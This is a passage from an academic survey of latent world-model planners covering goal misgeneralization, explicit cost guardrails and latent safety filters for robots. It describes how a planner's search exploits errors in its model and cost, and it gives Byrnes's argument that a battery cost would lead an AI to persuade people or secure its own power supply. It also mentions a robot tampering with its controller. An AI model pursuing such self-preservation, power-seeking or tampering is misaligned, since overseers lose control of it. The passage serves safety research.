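Dennett also requires a "special genealogy" for every false belief, an account of how the agent came to hold it. The false belief on Wall has a good one, because the recordings contained wrong positions before any search began. A single false belief about distance then predicts the agent's behaviour for many starts and goals. On Cube, the adversarial plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. If those mistakes have no common pattern, an observer needs a new false belief for each failure and can name it only after the failure.

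At that point, the beliefs no longer explain anything. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that even a brick has a behavioural objective, to do what it does, but that knowing this is useless. MacDermott and colleagues guard against such objectives by defining utility over variables that exclude the system's actions, and they mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. We need a similar restriction on the beliefs we attribute to a system, because any action can look like a sensible way to reach any goal if we assume a suitable belief.

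Even on Wall, one simple modeling error may not explain all the failures. Tian and colleagues also planned with five predictors, the released one and four they had retrained, and penalized plans on which the predictors disagreed. This raised success from 39% to 61%. If all five had underestimated movement in exactly the same way, they would have agreed about the bad plans, and the penalty would not have helped. At least some of the errors that the search exploited must therefore have differed between predictors, possibly because the data contained two conflicting rates of movement, which each predictor could combine differently.

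The objection is right that such a planner differs from a careful human one. A person who wants to arrive, and not just to expect to arrive, has reason to distrust a plan that looks good only because of a mistake. An ordinary latent planner judges plans only by their predicted cost, so it cannot count such a mistake against a plan. The round-trip check adds a limited second standard, though the planner can optimize against that too. The check reduced CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10%. At iteration 20 of the search, 80% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost with the check, compared with 44% without it.

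### Wrong model or wrong goal?

All three readings of the Wall case assume the cost is correct and attribute the failure to the model. Research on goal misgeneralization covers the other possibility, that a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that got stuck or died on the way would have shown a capability failure instead. Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function.

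*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck. When it was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner and kept incurring penalties.

In a latent planner, the predictor represents the dynamics, and the encoder and distance formula replace the reward function. Model error is therefore a capability failure, while cost error gives the planner the wrong goal. This division is clearer than in CoinRun, where a single network chose the actions and nobody could identify which part contained the goal. It is still imperfect, because the predictor and the cost both depend on the encoder.

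*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what the designers want, from goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a goal that looks right in training but proves wrong in use. Both can occur together. The distance cost in Wall is misspecified because it ignores the dividing wall even in familiar scenes. The lamp example with two identical rooms is closer to misgeneralization, since the cost ranked the goal first until the lighting changed. The comparison is loose because LeWM and DINO-WM never train on a reward that could have been correct. It fits PlaNet and TD-MPC2 better because they learn to predict a reward.

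Ngo and colleagues point out that improving a planner's dynamics model should reduce capability failures, but if its reward model is biased, the planner will then pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the flat with the lamp on, a better dynamics model would only take the robot to the wrong room more reliably.

#### When behaviour cannot tell them apart

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system could achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little more training.

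By this test, the simplified Wall agent could count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Fine-tuning on corrected labels made the real planner succeed much more often, which suggests that it was capable. If an experimenter always starts the simplified agent at 0, its behaviour also perfectly fits the goal of ending at twice the position shown in the goal image. An observer who sees only where the agent ends cannot tell whether it misjudges distances or has 20 as its goal.

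Moving the start to 5 resolves this. An agent that misjudges distances now ends at 15, whereas an agent that wants to be at twice the goal's position still ends at 20. But other cases remain ambiguous from every start. Suppose the true final state of a plan is $F(s, a)$, and the model always predicts $\varphi(F(s, a))$, where $\varphi$ is some fixed distortion. The first planner below has this faulty model and a correct distance $d$ to the goal $g$. The second has a perfect model and a faulty cost $d'$:

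$$\hat C_1(a) = d\big(\varphi(F(s,a)),\, g\big), \qquad \hat C_2(a) = d'\big(F(s,a),\, g\big), \quad d'(x, g) = d(\varphi(x), g).$$

Both planners assign the same cost to every plan, for every start and goal, so they always choose the same actions if they use the same search and random numbers. In the flat with two identical rooms, the first planner would predict that it ends up in the right-hand room when it ends up in the left-hand one. The second would correctly predict that it ends up in the left-hand room, but would treat that room as the goal. So no behavioural test could show which planner has a false belief and which has the wrong goal.

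The Wall error is different. In the simplified case, the real end point is $s + 2a$ and the predicted one is $s + a$, halfway between the start and the real end point. The prediction depends on both, so no single $\varphi$ can reproduce it. This is why changing the start was enough.

When behaviour doesn't settle the question, researchers can examine the mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues accept that this could have advantages over their own approach, but they consider reverse engineering neural networks too immature for now. A latent planner requires much less reverse engineering because its parts are already separate. Researchers can compare the predicted final state with the encoding of the real final image. These would differ for the first planner and match for the second. Researchers can also keep the cost but replace the predictor with a perfect simulator. The first planner would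 then go to the right-hand room, while the second would still go to the left-hand one.

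## Does an explicit cost let designers control what the system does?

In a latent planner, the cost is a separate piece of code that designers can read and replace. LeCun argues that this makes such planners safer than large language models, whose behaviour developers adjust by fine-tuning.

### The case for control

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the cost module two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and turns a current or predicted state into one number, the agent's immediate "discomfort". The critic is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The paper's suggested terms include pain, low battery charge, curiosity and discomfort at human suffering. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". A guardrail can then be one more term in the sum that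 the planner minimizes:

$$\hat C_{\text{total}}(a) = \hat C_{\text{task}}(a) + \sum_k w_k \sum_t c_k(\hat z_t),$$

where $c_k$ is zero when a predicted state respects rule $k$ and positive when it breaks it.

"The design of the intrinsic cost module determines the nature of the agent's behavior," LeCun writes. Another module, the configurator, can adjust the cost to produce different behaviour at different times. The intrinsic cost must be immune to learning and outside modification, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. Designers would therefore have to get the fixed terms right before deployment, and could later steer the system only through the configurator.

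LeCun (2023) kept these modules in slides on what he now called objective-driven AI. In a later talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". AMI Labs, a company he helped found, promises systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails" and lists industrial process control and healthcare among the uses. It does not explain in its statement how the guardrails would work.

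Existing planners support the simplest version of the claim, that designers can change what a system does by changing its cost. For example, Sobal and colleagues made a planner flee instead of seek a goal by flipping the sign of the cost.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such systems safe motivations, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code to put into the intrinsic cost. He accepts that this architecture might lead to controllable AI.

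Some of the proposed cost terms make the system harder to control. Suppose an AI has a cost for low battery charge and predicts that people might not recharge it. It then has a reason to persuade them to, or to secure a power supply that doesn't depend on them. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of almost any goal to give a capable planner reasons to gain resources, keep running and prevent changes to its goal. Deleting the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity would not solve the problem, because a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. The system may also need curiosity to learn. Treating the AI well would not be enough either. Kindness does not make a sociopath kind, and an AI without a built-in motive for kindness might cooperate only while it benefits.

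LeCun has argued that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, because it derives power-seeking from an ordinary goal and good planning, though the system must be able to predict what people will do. A PushT planner, which predicts 25 steps of pushing a block, cannot represent a plan to persuade someone to recharge it, so experiments with today's latent planners cannot test this part of the argument.

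Byrnes also doubts that the social terms would work. The paper describes them in a few phrases, so he guesses at an implementation:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
2. Have people rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with a negative weight for pain.
4. Train a network to predict the score, freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost.

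A room full of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips and thanking the machine, might get nearly perfect ratings on all five questions, which would mean the cost was misspecified.

Even with better questions, the score network would have to generalize to scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic to plans unlike any the system has tried. The search makes both problems harder because it favours plans whose cost the networks underestimate, just as it favours plans that benefit from the predictor's errors. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI edits films of happy people until some odd texture makes the score network respond more strongly than it would to any real scene.

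The evidence from small planners supports this last step only indirectly. Tian and colleagues showed that CEM exploits prediction errors, but Byrnes is concerned with errors in the cost and the critic. The persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2 is closer to Byrnes's concern, because the faulty component is a learned estimate of future reward. Byrnes also considers a penalty that keeps the system near familiar situations, but expects the obvious versions to stop it from learning or inventing anything new.

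### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes latent variables as input rather than raw camera images, which complicates some of the examples. Byrnes replied that this might help the score network generalize but would make labelling harder, because people cannot interpret the states they would have to label. He also saw a conflict between an intrinsic cost that must never change and latent variables that change as the system learns.

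This conflict could arise with AdaJEPA, which updates part of the encoder during a task. A frozen guardrail would then receive latent states from a different encoder than the one it was trained on. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning enough that people can keep checking the cost against it, perhaps with no major change to its high-level concepts for five years. That would give up most of the benefit of learning during use.

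A longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's architecture, which it calls H-JEPA. This module would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as saving power. Instrumental terms would normally dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, but social terms should dominate its plan for the day. If a day's plan were unusually instrumental, the controller would trigger replanning at a higher level or change the configuration.

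The post concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and adds that other practical approaches to alignment aren't provably safe either. It also proposes more critics, trained to judge whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other fields. The first response objected that nobody could tell from this description what code to write.

That objection applies more strongly to the extra critics, because each would be another learned network that the search could exploit. The controller is easier to specify, because the total cost is a sum and a programmer can compute each term's share. But those shares depend on predicted states, so the controller would miss harm that the world model fails to predict.

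### A guardrail sees only predicted states

Suppose designers know exactly what to forbid. An agent on a line must stay out of region X, everything beyond position 5. It starts at 0 and its goal is at 4. As in the simplified Wall case, each unit of action moves the agent two units, but the model predicts one unit. The guardrail rejects every plan with a predicted position beyond 5.

The planner chooses actions that add up to 4. The model predicts that the agent stops at 4, so the plan passes the guardrail. The agent actually travels to 8, three units into X. Raising the guardrail's weight $w_k$ would not help, because the predicted violation is zero at any weight.

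A safety margin can help. Actions that add up to $A$ take the agent from 0 to $2A$, so a complete plan is safe only if $A$ is at most 2.5. The guardrail would therefore need a margin of 2.5, which means rejecting predicted positions beyond 2.5. Replanning reduces the margin needed. If the agent executes at most one unit of action before observing its position again, it can overshoot the prediction by at most 1, so a margin of 1 is enough. But designers can choose either margin only if they know how wrong the model is.

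Guardrails can also miss violations that occur between predicted states. LeWM predicts one state for every five actions, so an agent could cross a narrow forbidden strip without any predicted state falling inside it.

### Filters that look beyond the next step

Some failures become unavoidable before they are visible. Suppose the agent now has momentum. At each step, it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves by the new speed. At position 3 with speed 3, it is still two units from X, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves by 2 and then by 1, ending at 6.

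Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies such states. It starts from a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative inside the forbidden set, and defines a safety value

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows $z$ after action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe. In the example, $\ell$ is 5 minus the position. The margins while braking are 2, 0 and −1, so $V = -1$, and no sequence of actions keeps the agent out of X.

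Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute an approximation of $V$ inside a latent world model. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

1. Train a world model on recordings that include failures.
2. Label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier on their latent states to serve as $\ell$.
3. Use reinforcement learning on the model's predictions to learn $V$ and a safety policy that keeps it as high as possible.
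4. During a task, predict the next latent state for each action that the robot's controller proposes. If $V$ is above a small threshold there, execute the action. Otherwise, execute the safety policy's action.

The filter can override any controller, including a planner, a learned policy or a person with a remote control. In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others. Another block fell in 18 of 50 trials without the filter and 10 of 50 with it, a difference that could still be chance. In one recorded failure, $V$ was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while $\ell$ became negative only at step 28, once they had fallen.

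Nakamura and colleagues also had a real Franka arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model was a DINO-WM trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four runs spilled only one sweet. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

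The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours but failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags but the predictor had not learned how the new ones move. In the braking example, a model that underestimates movement by half would predict moves of 1 and 0.5, ending at 4.5, and would give $V = 0.5$ even though the agent cannot avoid entering X.

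### Filters that allow for model error

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how missing data can make a filter overestimate safety. Their model's training data had no examples of a car entering one forbidden area. When they used the model to simulate driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place.

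Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. It uses the disagreement $u$ within an ensemble of predictors and replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin becomes negative when either the classifier detects a failure or $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The measure of disagreement is meant to reflect only what the predictors have not learned, leaving out randomness in the world.

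In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without making the top one fall off. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not completed | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

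UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the earlier filter but overrode the robot five times as often. The threshold comes from a statistical procedure that limits false alarms on familiar recordings but not how many wrong predictions go unnoticed.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a case much like the region X example. A simulated car drove through a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The latent safety filter and UNISafe both let it hit an obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed inside the zone, because all its members had learned the same slower speed. A third filter, ACoFi, also failed, because it checks whether the safety value agrees with the targets used to train it, and both came from the same wrong model.

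Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the encoding of the next real image. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of states the filter considers. It then uses the lowest safety value within a radius $q$ of the prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le q} V(z).$$

The radius is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of past errors, capped at a fixed maximum. When an error exceeds the radius, the filter lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius. Otherwise it raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These adjustments cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius.

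In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a real arm that could throw a tomato out of a dustpan, replaying recorded movements while the world model received delayed images. Their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier one. In simulated manipulation with similar disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often made the robot stall.

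Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often errors exceed the radius, but it is loose. With their settings for the simulated arm, the limit for a trial of $T$ steps is $0.3 + 17/T$, and it holds with at least 95% probability. In a trial of 100 steps, up to 47% of the errors could exceed the radius. The proof also assumes that new trials resemble the calibration data, and it covers only prediction errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot stays safe.

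The filter also can't respond to an error until it has observed it. In the braking example, it first observes an error when the agent is at position 5 instead of the predicted 4, and by then the agent can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore starts each trial with the maximum radius, but that helps only if the maximum is large enough to cover the error.

### What designers can change and inspect

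The more a system's other components have learned from its cost, the harder it is for designers to change the system's behaviour by changing that cost. In his colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) proposes training a policy on the planner's chosen actions so that the system can act without a search. If designers then changed the cost, the policy would still follow the old one.

| Intended change | What designers have to redo |
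|---|---|
| New goal image | encode one image |
| New weight for an existing term | nothing, if the planner has no critic |
| New rule, checked on predicted states | label examples and train a classifier |
| New rule, enforced by a latent safety filter | the same, and learn $V$ again |
| Any change to a cost that a critic predicts | retrain the critic |
| Any change, if a policy has replaced the search | retrain the policy |

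Separate components also allow more kinds of intervention. Byrnes himself says that researchers know where the world model and the value function are stored and how the system updates each one, which he considers a real difference from language models.

Designers can also inspect a plan's predicted outcome before the robot acts. Cao and Bansal trained a network that turns latent states back into images. In one trial, the images showed a vase tipping over, the predicted outcome that had triggered their filter. A person could review plans this way and reject those with bad outcomes, but only if the model predicts those outcomes. In the example with region X, the reviewer would see the agent standing safely at 4. Most of the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found would pass this review too.
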